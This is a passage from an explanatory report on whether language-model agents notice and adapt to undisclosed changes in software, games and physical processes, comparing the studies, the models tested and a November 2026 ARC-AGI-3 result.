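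The kind of novelty differs too. A language model has probably read about most of the things AGNI altered, because text encodings and configuration settings appear in manuals and online discussions. The changes break an assumption about a particular computer, but they involve familiar things, as a fan in Angry Birds is familiar to a person. Arbitrary rules like the altered Minecraft recipes are not familiar in this way, and the small model did badly on them without a program to correct it.

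Nearly all of this evidence comes from software and simulations. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026), which studies whether language-model agents can adapt to changes in an ongoing physical process, notes that physical feedback is noisy and incomplete, and that each trial can take time, use up materials or compromise safety. An agent that can rerun a failed command without these consequences can test its guesses much more easily.

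None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested on undisclosed changes were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hwang and Won's simulation used GPT-6 Astra, but only to propose repairs. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. However, learning a new game is a different ability from noticing that a familiar one has changed.
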